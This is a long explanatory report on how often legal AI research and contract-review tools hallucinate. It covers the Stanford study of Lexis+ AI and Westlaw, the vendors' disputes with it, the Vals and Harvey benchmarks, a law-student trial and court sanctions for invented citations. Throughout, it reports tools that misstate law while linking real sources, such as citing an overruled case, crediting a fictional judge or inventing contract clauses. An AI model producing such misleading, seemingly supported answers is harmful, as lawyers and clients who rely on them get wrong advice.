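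The tools hallucinated on every type of question, slightly more often on those specific to a jurisdiction or time. They were most accurate on questions with a false premise, which they often corrected. For example, Lexis+ AI was asked for a case showing that negligent government action can violate due process. It replied that only intentional action can, and cited cases for this. Das and colleagues found much worse results on the false-premise questions in their own benchmark. The labelling rules may explain part of the difference, because Magesh and colleagues counted an answer as correct if the tool replied that it had found no relevant sources, but only on false-premise questions.

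With 202 questions, sampling error is about 5 percentage points either way on Lexis+ AI's rate of 17% and 6 or 7 points on Westlaw's rate of 33%. The gap between them is therefore too large to be due to chance, at least for questions like these.

### How a real citation comes to support a false statement

Each tool listed the documents it had retrieved, so the researchers could compare them with the answer to look for the likely causes of each hallucination. Many hallucinations had more than one. Poor retrieval contributed to 47% of Lexis+ AI's hallucinated answers and 20% of Westlaw's, while reasoning errors contributed to 28% and 61%. Westlaw's hallucinations therefore involved misreporting a useful document more often than Lexis+ AI's did, and involved finding the wrong document less often.

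#### The fictional judge

An embedding search returns the closest match even when the right document does not exist. For the question about notable opinions by Judge Luther A. Wilgarten, the closest match was *Luther v. Locke*, a 2010 order from a federal trial court in Virginia. Magesh and colleagues suggest that the order matched because its plaintiff was called William Luther and it uses the word "judge" nine times in about 900 words.

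Lexis+ AI then combined a real order with the question's premise that Wilgarten had written something, and named Wilgarten as the order's author. Its next sentences described an appeal from "Judge Ellis's decision", which hardly fits an opinion by Wilgarten. Judge Brinkema wrote the order, and Ellis had made an earlier decision in the case. The order was also not notable, since it was unpublished and only one decision outside the case's own history had cited it. A lawyer who followed the link would still have found a real document with the right name and citation.

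#### The overruled case

Lexis+ AI's use of the overruled *Casey* decision on abortion came from a trial run, so it is not part of the 17%. The counted answers include a similar error about police searches of cars. Lexis+ AI wrote that if a driver cannot produce identification, officers may search the places in the car where a wallet might be hidden. It relied on a California case, *Arturo D.*, and cited *People v. Lopez* in support. But *Lopez* is the decision that overruled *Arturo D.*

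The search had found the right case. A court normally has to describe a rule before overruling it, so an opinion like *Lopez* contains a clear statement of the old rule in the same vocabulary as the question. The model probably treated this description as current law. A citator would give little warning, since *Lopez* is good law and the problem is with the case it discusses. A lawyer who opened *Lopez* and searched for "wallet" could well find a passage that matched the answer, and would have to read on to what the court decided to discover the mistake.

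#### Other errors in reading cases

Several of Westlaw's errors came from confusing who had said what. One answer credited a court with recognising users' intellectual property in the online game Second Life, when the court was only describing an announcement by the defendant, the company that ran the game. Another stated that a federal appeals court had found a statute unconstitutional, when the court had rejected the defendant's argument that it was. A third described the Nebraska Supreme Court as reversing a US Supreme Court decision on federal law, which no state court can do.

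Westlaw's tool also repeated propositions from overruled cases without citing any case. Magesh and colleagues suspect that it wrote the text first, added citations afterwards, and left out any case red-flagged in KeyCite, Westlaw's citator. If so, a feature meant to keep bad law out of answers removed only the citations, which would make the statements most likely to be false the hardest to check.

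### The dispute with the vendors

Before the study, LexisNexis advertised "100% hallucination-free linked legal citations", and Thomson Reuters said it avoided hallucinations by relying on Westlaw's trusted content. Casetext, which Thomson Reuters bought in 2023, said its CoCounsel assistant "does not make up facts". According to Magesh and colleagues, none of the three companies had published evidence for these claims.

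The study also quoted Mike Dahn, head of Westlaw product management, who had said in a podcast that RAG reduces hallucinations "to nearly zero". The fuller quotation in LawNext's *Stanford Will Augment Its Study Finding That AI Legal Research Tools Hallucinate* (2024) shows that Dahn was talking about made-up cases and statutes in Westlaw's AI-Assisted Research. He may have been close to right about those, since most of the study's published examples involve real cases that the tools misdescribed. However, Westlaw's tool did attribute to the federal bankruptcy rules a paragraph they do not contain.

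#### Access to Westlaw

The version released in May 2024 did not cover Westlaw's AI-Assisted Research. Thomson Reuters had refused three requests for access, so the researchers tested Ask Practical Law AI instead. Critics objected that this compared a full research service from LexisNexis with a library of how-to guides from Thomson Reuters. Thomson Reuters said that Ask Practical Law AI was never intended for researching primary law.

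In one published example that drew particular attention, the researchers asked Ask Practical Law AI why Justice Ginsburg dissented in *Obergefell*, the same-sex marriage case. She had joined the majority, but the tool attributed her supposed dissent to her views on international copyright, according to Stanford HAI's *AI on Trial* (2024), a summary by the researchers' own institute. Greg Lambert, who runs knowledge services at the law firm Jackson Walker, put the same question to Westlaw's tool, which correctly answered that she had not dissented. The example came from a trial run and did not affect the rates, but Lambert's complaint about the choice of product was fair.

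Daniel Ho, who co-wrote the study, told LawNext that the refusals illustrated its main point, that this market lacks transparency. Magesh and colleagues also quote Thomson Reuters marketing that offered Practical Law as a way for attorneys to give accurate answers across all major practice areas, so testing it on general questions was less odd than the company suggested.

Thomson Reuters then granted access to Westlaw's AI tool. LawNext's *In Redo of Its Study, Stanford Finds Westlaw's AI Hallucinates at Double* (2024) reported that the tool had a hallucination rate of 33%, nearly twice that of either Lexis+ AI or the product that Thomson Reuters had called the wrong one to test. However, Westlaw's tool gave accurate answers about twice as often as that product did.

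#### The vendors' own figures

Dahn replied for Thomson Reuters that internal testing showed an accuracy rate of about 90%. Two lawyers graded each answer, and a more senior lawyer settled disagreements. He thought the study found a higher error rate partly because it included types of question that customers rarely or never ask. He also said the product's home page had warned of occasional inaccuracies since the product launched.

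Outsiders cannot check this vendor's evaluation of its own product without the questions and grades, but it could still be right for the questions it covered. Magesh and colleagues acknowledge that their 202 questions are not a representative sample. Only the vendors know what customers usually ask. The researchers chose difficult questions because lawyers need research most when the law is unsettled, and because the vendors had claimed to have solved hallucination. A lawyer with a routine question may therefore do better than their study suggests, but the study seems the safer guide for questions on which the courts disagree.

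LexisNexis also reported a much lower rate from its own analysis. Jeffrey Pfeifer, its chief product officer, said that the researchers had never contacted the company and had used a broader definition of hallucination. He said the company's promise applied to "linked" citations, which a user can open and read. LexisNexis had also released an upgraded version of Lexis+ AI in late April 2024, just after the tests, and the researchers agree that their results don't cover it. The company still publicised its ranking in *Stanford Study Finds Lexis+ AI Provides Accurate Responses at More Than Three Times the Rate of Thomson Reuters Product*.

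Ho told Steven Lerner of Law360 Pulse that companies claiming their systems do not hallucinate should supply the evidence, and that independent academics should not have to.

#### How much harm a bad citation does

Two months later, Dahn explained his position more fully in *How Harmful Are Errors in AI Research Results?* (2024). He preferred the word "errors" to "hallucinations" because customers care as much about a real case that does not fit the question as about an invented one. He considered a wrong reference in an otherwise correct answer fairly harmless, since a researcher who reads the cited case will notice the mistake. Magesh and colleagues think such references may be more dangerous than invented cases.

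Dahn and the researchers disagree mostly about whether lawyers will read the cited sources. Dahn assumes they will do so before relying on them, so a bad reference only wastes some of their time. The researchers are concerned about a lawyer who sees a working link to a real case and checks no further. Dahn's argument is also weaker for errors like the one involving *Lopez*, where the cited opinion appears at first to confirm the answer. He acknowledges that checking the cited sources does not always reveal that an answer is entirely wrong.

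Dahn wrote that even if errors fell to 1%, lawyers would still have to check every answer. By then, customers had asked Westlaw's tool more than 1.5 million questions. If the company's own 90% accuracy figure held for all of them, around 150,000 answers would have been inaccurate in some way.

### The Vals study of July 2025

Vals AI's October 2025 *VLAIR* report on legal research tested newer products. The company, which evaluates AI systems, collected 200 questions on US law and reference answers from large law firms, and later dropped one question that named the wrong jurisdiction. In July 2025, it put the questions to three specialist products (Alexi, Counsel Stack and Midpage) and to ChatGPT with web search. Lawyers from a US firm answered the same questions without generative AI.

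At least two lawyers or law librarians graded each answer without knowing who or what had written it. Accuracy made up 50% of the score, and the quality of the cited sources, which Vals calls authoritativeness, made up 40%. The remaining 10% depended on whether the answer was clear enough to send to a colleague or client.

The AI products scored between 74% and 78% overall, compared with 69% for the lawyers. On accuracy alone, the specialist products scored 78% to 81% and ChatGPT scored 80%. The specialist products scored an average of 6 points higher than ChatGPT on sources. ChatGPT scored higher on sources only for questions that needed very recent material, presumably because it could search the open web while legal products often search only their own databases.

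These scores can't be converted into hallucination rates because graders gave partial credit. An accuracy score of 80% could mean that a fifth of the answers were worthless or that every answer had a modest flaw. Similarly, a low score for sources could reflect missing, weak or misgrounded citations. LLRX's *What the Science Says About Hallucinations in Legal Research* (2026) nevertheless interprets the accuracy scores as errors in about one response in five. It also concludes that the best legal tools hallucinate 15% to 25% of the time, but that range mixes general errors with hallucinations.

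The AI products beat the lawyers on 150 questions, by an average of 31 points. The lawyers' answers were shorter and often left out parts of the reference answer, but fewer of them scored zero. That matters to someone who has to rely on a single answer, because an incomplete answer is usually less dangerous than a completely wrong one.

Some features of the test probably helped the AI products. The questions specified where to look, for example in federal case law, and choosing the wrong jurisdiction is one of the main ways legal research fails. On the 14 questions that involved more than one jurisdiction, scores were 14 points lower on average, although ChatGPT's did not fall. ChatGPT also earned partial credit for some answers it gave from its own knowledge after saying it could not find the case or statute. Such answers may be right, but they give the lawyer no source to check them against.

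The largest gap is that LexisNexis, Thomson Reuters and vLex, which makes the research tool Vincent AI, did not take part. Vals AI invited the most widely used research vendors, but it tests a product only with the vendor's consent and lets vendors withdraw before publication. Some vendors that had signed up for legal research in an earlier Vals study declined to join this one. If companies with poor results are more likely to stay out, the published scores will be better than those of the market as a whole. Vals discloses that at least one participant is also its customer.

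### A randomised trial with law students

Schwarcz, Manning and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Powered Lawyering*, measured errors in finished work, which is closer to what reaches a client or a court. They compared Vincent AI, which uses RAG, with OpenAI's o1-preview, which works through a problem before answering but had no legal database. The trial ran in October and early November 2024, according to its registration, *The Impact of Specialized AI tools for Lawyering Tasks*.

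The participants were 127 law students at Minnesota and Michigan, according to the 2025 working paper. *Is AI Accurate Enough for Legal Work?*, by Clio, which now sells Vincent AI, gives 137 for the published version. Each student completed six assignments, such as a client email, a legal memo and the analysis of a complaint. They did two with no AI, two with o1-preview and two with Vincent AI, in random order (Michigan Law Quadrangle, 2025).

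LawNext's *Another New Study of Legal AI Shows Some Models Can Significantly Improve* (2025) reports that graders found 3 hallucinations in work done with Vincent AI and 11 in work done with o1-preview. If all 127 students finished, they used each tool for 254 pieces of work, so there was about one hallucination for every 85 pieces with Vincent AI and one for every 23 with o1-preview.

The difference is in the expected direction, but the numbers are small. If the two tools hallucinated at the same rate and the errors were independent, 14 errors would split at least as unevenly as 3 and 11 about 6% of the time. The evidence would be weaker still if several of the errors came from one student's work.

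The abstract of the working paper *AI-Powered Lawyering* reports roughly as many hallucinations with Vincent AI as with no AI. The tool's vendor, vLex, said in its press release *Ready for Primetime* (2025) that Vincent AI hallucinated less than the students did unaided. The abstract's more cautious wording is right, because Vincent AI's three errors are too few to establish a difference.

These counts are much lower than the 17% to 33% in the Stanford study, but they do not show that the tools had improved. The students could correct an AI error before handing in their work, and most of the assignments were drafting or analysis, which might need few citations. The results also don't show how many errors the students caught. If they caught most of them, the low counts may be due as much to their corrections as to the software.

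Both tools improved the quality of the work on four of the six assignments, o1-preview by roughly 10% to 28% and Vincent AI by 8% to 15%. Evidence that they improved accuracy was mixed, except on one assignment where o1-preview made the work more accurate. That assignment was about a single document, a complaint, which the students had in front of them. This fits with o1-preview's lack of a legal database, which matters less when the source is at hand. The two law schools and two law firms paid for the trial, while OpenAI and vLex provided only free access.

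### What this means for tools on sale in late 2026

The Stanford rates are for product versions that lawyers can no longer buy. LLRX's *"Hallucinations" by West & Lexis AI?* (2026) advises caution with the study, noting that LexisNexis released Protégé in January 2025 and Thomson Reuters released its newer CoCounsel in August 2025. The study's ranking of the vendors is just as dated. Lexis+ AI's lead over Westlaw depended on how each company had built its search and which model it used, and both companies have had more than two years to change these. The Vals scores are more recent, but they cover smaller vendors and don't show how either company's tools perform.

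Current products probably make fewer errors, because the underlying models have improved so much since GPT-4, but a better model does not guarantee a better research tool. In tests by Das and colleagues, GPT-5 with embedding search gave more faulty answers on the GDPR than the older GPT-4o did with the same kind of search. Longer answers may explain part of that gap, but a lawyer would still have had more bad answers to catch. Customers therefore learn little about how well a product now handles citations when its vendor announces a new model.

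The same kinds of error will probably persist even as the error rates change. An overruling opinion still has to describe the rule it overrules, so a tool can present the old rule as current law, and a search for something that does not exist can still return a close match. In April 2026, a federal appeals court found false quotations from real authorities in a brief prepared with CoCounsel (*United States v. Farris*). One brief doesn't show how often this happens, but it does show that the newer products have not removed the need to read the cited case.

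The results are also weak evidence of how the tools handle other countries' law. LLRX describes a 2025 study, *Place Matters*, that gave GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro the same legal scenarios set in different cities. The hallucination rate was 45% for Los Angeles, 55% for London and 61% for Sydney. These were general models from 2024, and a tool with a good Australian database might not show the same pattern. Still, a tool's score on American questions may not apply to a Sydney firm's work.

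A firm can get more relevant evidence by testing a product on past questions whose answers it already knows, provided it tests enough of them. Even if 50 answers contain no hallucinations, the true rate on such questions could be as high as 6%.

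## How accurately do AI systems read contracts and case files?

An AI system that reads an uploaded contract has to find every part of the document that affects the answer and combine those parts correctly, though it does not have to find the right law. In an early 2025 test, the best product got about 95% of the required points right when each question concerned a single document. In late 2026, two companies tested AI systems on whole assignments, such as writing a memo on a folder of contracts. The best systems met about 95% of the individual requirements, but they met all of them on only 21% to 27% of the assignments.

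### What counts as a faithful result

| Task | A faithful result |
|---|---|
| Extracting clauses | The exact wording and location of every relevant clause, or a statement that there is none |
| Answering a question about a file | An answer that still holds after applying the definitions, exceptions and amendments elsewhere in the file |
| Comparing a draft with a standard | Every difference of substance, and no differences that are not there |
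| Marking up changes | The requested changes, with the rest of the text intact |
| Summarising a transcript | What each speaker said, attributed to the right person, including later corrections |
| Building a chronology | The relevant events in order, with the source's dates, and with allegations kept apart from established facts |

A lawyer can check a quoted clause in seconds by searching the contract for its words. But to check that the system has quoted every relevant clause, or that the contract has none, the lawyer has to read the whole contract, which is the work they hoped to avoid.

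Comparing a draft with a template clause requires two checks. *LLMs in Interpreting Legal Documents* (2025) describes testing whether the draft contains everything in the template, then whether the template contains everything in the draft, to find any additions. Page and line numbers make checking against transcripts easier. *Supporting Humans in Evaluating AI Summaries of Legal Depositions* (2026) presents a prototype that uses them to link facts to the testimony.

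### Why contracts are hard to read

Contracts give ordinary words special meanings and usually define them only once. Wu and Xiao (2026), in *When Local Definitions Are Missing*, give the example of a distribution agreement that defines "Trademarks" as the names listed in Exhibit A. Another clause requires the distributor to report unauthorised use of the Trademarks, so this duty does not cover a confusingly similar name that is not on the list. OpenAI's GPT-5.6-terra got this wrong when it was given only the reporting clause, and right when it was also given the definition.

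The agreement comes from CUAD, a public collection of 510 commercial contracts in which trained law students, supervised by lawyers, marked 41 types of clause. When Wu and Xiao searched CUAD contracts as a RAG system would, only 29% to 44% of the retrieved sets of passages included the definition the question depended on. Without definitions, GPT-5.6-terra got an estimated 13.2% of 6,529 questions wrong. Supplying the definition fixed only about half the errors on contracts, so the models also had trouble with other parts of the questions. These figures are rough because a language model wrote the answer key. When two models checked 20 of the contract answers against the sources, both agreed with the key on only 13.

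Asking the question again is a weak safeguard. In a separate test with made-up business vocabulary, DeepSeek V4 Flash got 229 questions wrong, and on 93 of them it repeated the same wrong answer in all ten further attempts.

Cross-references cause similar trouble. If clause 9 provides an indemnity "subject to clause 4.2", a system that retrieves only clause 9 will overstate the indemnity. *Better Call CLAUSE* (2025) tests whether models detect flaws that researchers planted in contracts, including broken cross-references and misused defined terms.

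### A liability cap that changes

An accurate quotation can mislead if the clause has since been amended. Suppose clause 12.2 of a 2022 services agreement says that "the Supplier's total liability shall not exceed £500,000", and a 2025 amendment says that "the figure in clause 12.2 shall be £2,000,000". In 2026 the supplier causes a loss of £1.5 million, and the customer's lawyer asks an AI system for the liability cap. If the system quotes only the original clause, the lawyer may think the cap is £1 million below the loss, when the amended cap is high enough to cover it.

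The amendment never uses the word "liability", so a search is likely to rank the original clause well above it. The system answers that the cap is £500,000, quotes clause 12.2 word for word and links to it. The lawyer opens the link, finds the quotation and advises the customer to settle for £500,000, which is £1 million less than the amended contract allows.

The answer is faithful to the retrieved passage but not to the contract as amended. A tool that checks answers only against retrieved passages would label it as supported. The date of the loss also matters, because the old cap might still apply to a loss that occurred before the amendment took effect.

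One remedy is to store a complete copy of the contract for each date it changed, but *Beyond Probabilistic Similarity* (2026) warns that near-identical copies can then crowd the search results. The system in *Accurate Legal Reasoning at Scale* (2026) instead gives each version of a clause a start date and an end date, and allows only one version to apply on any day. This would solve the problem in the example if someone had correctly linked the amendment to clause 12.2.

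Giving the model the whole file avoids the search problem, but the model must still apply the amendment, and models were weakest at tracking changes in the long-document tests by Yen and colleagues. The CUAD tests described below cover one contract at a time, so they are of little use for estimating how often systems miss an amendment in a separate document.

### Missed clauses and invented ones

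*ContractEval* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2025) gave 19 models the full text of 102 contracts from the CUAD dataset and asked them to quote the sentences relevant to each clause type, or to reply "no related clause". "No related clause" was the correct answer to about 70% of the 4,128 questions.

The study reports how often each model wrongly replied that there was no clause. It does not give the rate of the opposite error, quoting a clause where the annotators found none, but its F1 and F2 scores make it possible to calculate one. Both scores combine precision (P) and recall (R), with F2 giving more weight to recall:

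- 2/F1 = 1/P + 1/R
- 5/F2 = 1/P + 4/R

GPT 4.1 scored 0.641 on F1 and 0.672 on F2, which implies a recall of about 0.69 and a precision of about 0.60. Since only 30% of the questions had a clause to quote, it must have quoted one on about 20% of the questions that had none. The last column of the table shows the same calculation for five of the models.

| Model | Replied "no related clause" when there was one | Quoted a clause when there was none (calculated) |
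|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.0% | 85% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1.1% | 49% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 2.5% | 32% |
| GPT 4.1 | 7.1% | 20% |
| Qwen3 8B (compressed) | 30.6% | 6% |

Among these five models, those that missed fewer clauses invented more. Gemma 3 4B scored perfectly in the first column only because it nearly always quoted something. Buyers therefore need to know how often a vendor's system invents clauses as well as how often it misses them.

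A clause counted as invented in this test may be a real sentence that belongs to a different clause type, or in some cases a real clause that the annotators overlooked. The first column also excludes partial misses. GPT 4.1 quoted the full marked text for only about 69% of the questions that had a clause (its recall), so it usually found something but often left part of it out.

The same trade-off affects an extraction model based on RoBERTa, a much smaller and older language model. In *Abstention Errors and Segment Support in CUAD*, Tekin (2026) set the model to aim for 90% of the marked passages. It found 82.2% of them, but it also returned text for 45.4% of the 2,938 questions that had no marked clause. A firm reviewing contracts before an acquisition might accept that many false alarms to avoid missing a liability, while a firm sorting thousands of routine contracts might not.

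Yadav and Gurugubelli (2026) measured both kinds of error directly in *LegalHalluLens*. They gave four models the full text of all 510 CUAD contracts, three times each, and asked about all 41 clause types.

| Model | Missed clauses | Invented clauses |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 4.5% | 19.1% |
| Qwen3 32B | 10.8% | 13.4% |
| GPT-5.2 | 11.6% | 11.8% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 18.0% | 7.7% |

The study's accuracy figures imply that an average contract has about 13 of the 41 clause types. On such a contract, Gemini 3 Flash would report about five clauses that aren't there and miss fewer than one that is, while Llama would make about two errors of each kind. Llama had the highest overall accuracy of the four (89.0%), largely because most clause types are absent from most contracts, so a model that often answers "not present" is often right. It missed 52.8% of the numeric clauses that were present.

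In the study's headline result, the models got the content wrong in 51% to 57% of the clauses they correctly detected. This probably greatly overstates how often the content was unfaithful. A single language model graded the answers, with no human check, and compared each one with the annotators' excerpt instead of the contract. It was instructed to count any exception that appeared in only one of the two texts as a mismatch, so a model could fail for accurately quoting an exception from the sentence after the excerpt. The counts of missed and invented clauses don't depend on this grader, so they are more reliable.

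Models mishandle missing clauses when applying contracts as well as when extracting from them. *A Benchmark for Gap and Overlap Analysis* (2026) tests models on 58 scenarios against ten synthetic life insurance contracts, with covered, denied and not applicable as the possible outcomes. The models often answered "denied" when no clause governed the situation. That answer implies that the contract contains an exclusion, and a policyholder's lawyer might waste time looking for it or, worse, accept that it exists.

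### The Vals report of February 2025

Vals AI tested commercial products on a wider range of document work. Its first legal report covered four products and seven tasks. US law firms, most of them large, supplied the questions, documents and model answers. An outsourcing company recruited lawyers to do the same work without generative AI. The lawyers believed the work came from an ordinary client.

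Each reference answer listed the points that a correct response needed, and a language model checked each response for those points one by one. The scores below are roughly the share of points that each response included. A dash means the product has no published score for that task. EDGAR is the US securities regulator's database of company filings.

| Task | Questions | Lawyers | CoCounsel | Vincent AI | Harvey Assistant | Oliver |
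|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data extraction | 30 | 71.1% | 73.2% | 69.2% | 75.1% | 64.0% |
| Document questions | 30 | 70.1% | 89.6% | 72.7% | 94.8% | 74.0% |
| Summarisation | 20 | 50.3% | 77.2% | 58.9% | 72.1% | 62.4% |
| Redlining | 20 | 79.7% | – | 53.6% | 59.4% or 65.0% | – |
| Transcript analysis | 30 | 53.7% | – | 64.8% | 77.8% | – |
| Chronologies | 10 | 80.2% | 78.0% | – | 80.2% | 66.9% |
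| EDGAR research | 100 | 70.1% | – | – | – | 55.2% |

The report gives two redlining scores for Harvey Assistant, 59.4% and 65.0%, because its text and its results table disagree. The lower score is probably right, since 41 of the task's 69 required points is 59.4% and no whole number of points comes to 65.0%.

The lawyers did better than the products on redlining (marking up changes to a contract) and on EDGAR research. One redlining question included a PDF of a licence agreement with a single new clause marked and asked what had changed. The lawyers found the clause and explained it briefly. Vincent AI could not tell the new text from the old and asked for both versions. Harvey Assistant found the new clause but also reported many nonexistent changes. The products did much better when the question included the two clauses as plain text. Vals AI tested both companies' general assistants,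 not their dedicated redlining features, so the scores may understate what customers could do with the full products.

The products outperformed the lawyers most clearly on questions about a single document and on summaries. When asked whether a contract allowed termination for breach, the lawyers correctly answered yes but didn't mention that the other party sometimes had a set period to fix the breach. All four products did. However, responses earn credit for each required point and may not lose any for adding a false statement. Vals AI found that longer responses tended to score higher on some tasks. The results are therefore better evidence of how much the products omitted than of how much they invented.

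Smaller differences in the table mean little. The report's margins of error are single standard errors, about 3 points each on data extraction, so Harvey Assistant's 4-point lead over the lawyers could easily be due to chance.

On the extraction questions, all the products could copy out a clause headed "Assignment". When asked for all text disclaiming warranties, every product found at least one of the three relevant clauses, but none found all three. Another question required finding any "most favored nation" clause, a promise to treat a customer at least as well as any other. The contract contained such a promise about access to staff but never used the term. CoCounsel and the lawyers found it, Harvey Assistant returned an irrelevant passage, and the other two products found nothing. The hardest question required extracting 40 items from three credit agreements. CoCounsel got 61.7% right,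 the lawyers 39.2% and Oliver 11.7%.

Transcripts posed a different difficulty because a later page can change the meaning of an earlier one. One question asked how many lawyers represented Elizabeth Holmes, the former head of the blood-testing company Theranos, at her 2017 testimony. Page 2 lists three lawyers as representing her. On page 14, two lawyers for the company say they also represent her as chief executive, so the expected answer was five. Only Vincent AI got it right. The answer "three" would have looked correct to a lawyer who checked it against page 2.

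LexisNexis withdrew Lexis+ AI from the study before publication. According to Artificial Lawyer's *Vals Publishes Results of First Legal AI Benchmark Study*, the company said a major upgrade had made the results out of date. The results for the remaining products are now out of date too. For example, the version of CoCounsel in the study dates from August 2024.

### Harvey's Legal Agent Benchmark

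Harvey, which sells legal AI software to law firms, published its own benchmark in May 2026. It tests agents, meaning models that can open files, search them, run code and revise their work over many steps. *Open-Sourcing Harvey's Long Horizon Legal Agent Benchmark* (Grupen, Pereyra and Pereyra, 2026) describes 1,250 tasks in 24 practice areas, with more than 75,000 grading criteria, or about 60 per task.

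In one task, the agent receives a short instruction from a partner and the files for a fictional $458 million acquisition, which include eight important contracts mixed with less relevant documents. The agent must find the provisions that apply when a company changes owner and write a memo for the board. The memo has to meet 57 criteria on nine planted issues. These issues include an exclusive licence that becomes non-exclusive after the sale and conflicting definitions of "change of control" that the agent must reconcile across the contracts.

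An agent passes a task only if it meets every criterion. Grupen and colleagues argue that a report covering eight of ten risks is not 80% useful, because a missing risk could change the price or surface after the deal closes. This is a good argument when the omission is major. But the criteria also cover things like formatting, and a partner would fix one formatting error in a memo and still use it. The pass rate is therefore closer to the share of work that needs no correction than to the share that is useful.

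All-or-nothing grading also makes the scores very low. An agent with an independent 95% chance of meeting each of 60 criteria would pass only 4.6% of tasks (0.95⁶⁰). At 99%, it would pass 55%.

The first results, on a private set of similar tasks, appeared three weeks later in *Initial Results on Legal Agent Benchmark* (Grupen, Pereyra and Pereyra, 2026). Claude Opus 4.7 passed 7.1% of the tasks, GPT-5.5 2.1% and Gemini 3.5 Flash 0.8%. Pass rates averaged 1.5 percentage points higher in runs where the agent checked its draft and then revised it. Grupen et al. conclude that no single model suits all legal work and that the best products will combine several. Harvey's product combines models, so the company has an interest in this conclusion, although different models did lead in different practice areas.

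#### Results since the launch

Two outside companies now run versions of the benchmark on 120 private tasks from Harvey. Artificial Analysis, which compares AI models, published its first results in July in *Announcing Harvey LAB-AA* (2026). Claude Fable 5 scored highest, at 14.2%, and 13 of the 28 models passed no tasks.

On the newer version, Artificial Analysis' *Harvey LAB-AA v1.1 Benchmark*, OpenAI's Astra for Law 6.2 had the top score in early December 2026, at 20.8%. It met 94.4% of the individual criteria. Scores from the two versions are not comparable, but there are signs of progress within the newer one. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, released in September, scored 8.6%, and GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November, scored 15.0%.

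The newer version also measures faithfulness more directly. The original criteria mostly list what a document must contain, so an agent could meet them all and still invent something. Artificial Analysis therefore checks each document against the task's source files and gives no credit for work with a material hallucination, meaning one that would mislead a reader on a point of substance. Astra for Law averaged 0.03 material hallucinations per task, or about four across the whole set. Among the 15 top-ranked entries, Meta's Muse Spark 1.3 met the highest share of the criteria (96.0%) but also had the most material hallucinations, averaging 1.68 per task, or about 200 in all.

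Google's Gemini 4 Argon led Vals AI's *HLAB-Vals-1.1* (19 November 2026), passing 27.1% of tasks and meeting 96.3% of criteria. This version grades only the criteria and uses different software and judge models, so its scores are not comparable with those from Artificial Analysis. The hallucination check in the Artificial Analysis version may still explain part of the gap between them. Meta's Muse Wonder Full scored 23.3% in the Vals version and 13.1% in the Artificial Analysis version, while GPT-6.2 Astra, which hallucinated much less, scored 16.3% and 15.0%.

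Before the Vals run, Harvey removed 17 criteria that no agent could have met. Because an agent must meet every criterion to pass a task, up to 17 of the 120 tasks may have been impossible to pass. Any earlier results on the same tasks would therefore have been too low.

### Why contract errors rarely become public

None of these studies traces an error to a financial loss, and a loss from a misread contract is much less likely to be discovered than an invented citation. In court, an opponent has a reason to check a filing, and the judge may describe its errors in a public order, as happened with invented trial testimony in New Mexico. A contract summary usually goes to a client who hired the lawyer to avoid reading the contract, and the other party to the contract never sees the summary.

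The error may also have no effect for years. If a system misreads a liability cap, nobody may notice until a claim is large enough to reach it. The parties may then settle or go to private arbitration, and any complaint against the law firm may end in a confidential settlement. Even a public judgment might record that the lawyer gave wrong advice without mentioning the software.

Confidentiality limits the research too. Vals AI wanted to use law firms' existing work in its study, but the firms were uncomfortable sharing it or unable to. It also dropped a planned task on searching large collections of litigation documents because it could not get the data. Researchers therefore rely on substitutes such as CUAD, whose contracts come from public company filings, and Harvey's fictional deals. CUAD and its annotations have been public since 2021, so models may have been trained on the answers.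 If so, they would score higher on CUAD than on a client's unpublished contract.

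## How have courts responded to invented citations and testimony?

Courts have usually responded to invented citations with a warning or a small fine. They have reserved heavier penalties mainly for lawyers who hid the cause of the error or repeated it. Judges hold whoever signed a filing responsible for its contents, whichever tool produced them.

### What the case counts measure

Damien Charlotin, a lawyer and researcher in Paris, maintains the count that courts and journalists usually cite. By 23 November 2026, he had identified 2,334 decisions worldwide, according to Robert (2026), in *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings*. Charlotin's *AI Hallucination Cases* includes a decision if the court found or implied that a party relied on AI-invented material and discussed this more than in passing. It also includes some decisions in which someone alleged AI use but the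 court did not confirm it.

Most of the people who filed this material were not lawyers. Vaquill, a company that sells legal data, analysed a copy of the database from 12 October 2026 that held 2,184 decisions, including 1,492 from the United States. People representing themselves were responsible in 885 of the US cases (59%) and lawyers in 587 (39%). *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records* (Hicks, 2026) reports more than 800 cases worldwide involving licensed lawyers. An earlier analysis of 114 US cases, *Who's Submitting AI-Tainted Filings in Court?* (Pfefferkorn), found that about 90% of the lawyers worked alone or in small firms. These lawyers may have fewer colleagues to check their work, and larger firms may also be better at catching errors before anyone else sees them.

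Courts seldom establish which tool was responsible. Vaquill found a named tool in only 117 of the 587 US lawyer cases. About 57 of these involved ChatGPT or another GPT model, and roughly 30 to 40 involved a product sold to lawyers, such as CoCounsel. These numbers can't show which tool is more reliable, because nobody knows how many filings lawyers prepared with each.

The database also contains little about errors in describing a user's own documents. In late January 2026, 47 of Charlotin's 50 most recent entries included at least one invented legal authority. Only three included a false statement about the case's own exhibits or submissions, and two of those appear to be the same Maryland case. This is probably because citations are easier for courts to check. A judge's assistant can look up a citation in seconds, but checking a statement about testimony means finding the right passage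 in the trial record.

None of these counts gives an error rate. LexBlog's *What AI hallucinations in law actually are* divides about 40 million US cases filed since January 2023 by some 955 documented incidents and gets one incident per 41,000 cases. But most of those cases may have involved no AI, and the 955 incidents include only errors that a court noticed and wrote about. Measuring an error rate would require checking every citation and factual statement in a sample of filings known to be AI-assisted.

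Lawyers sometimes miss errors in both their own filings and their opponents'. In *LNU v. Blanche*, an immigration case, the government's lawyers responded to a brief without mentioning its two invented cases. The side that filed the brief found them while preparing for the hearing.

An entry in a tracker also doesn't prove that AI caused the error. A commercial tracker of AI incidents listed *State v. Smith*, a criminal appeal in which the Nebraska Supreme Court found two fictitious citations on 4 December 2026. The lawyer admitted that she had not checked them properly but denied using generative AI to write that part of the brief. According to Newsroom America's *THE CAT ANOMALY #22* (2026), the court struck out the citations and the arguments that relied on them, and referred her to its disciplinary counsel without deciding where the citations came from.

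British counts are smaller. *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker* (Lee, 2026) reached 100 confirmed or suspected cases in late October. The Bureau of Investigative Journalism searched published judgments from England and Wales and found at least 25 cases in 2026 with undisclosed AI use or other problems with AI tools, according to Bot Mutiny's *England and Wales Courts* (2026), citing a Guardian report.

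### The case that made the problem known

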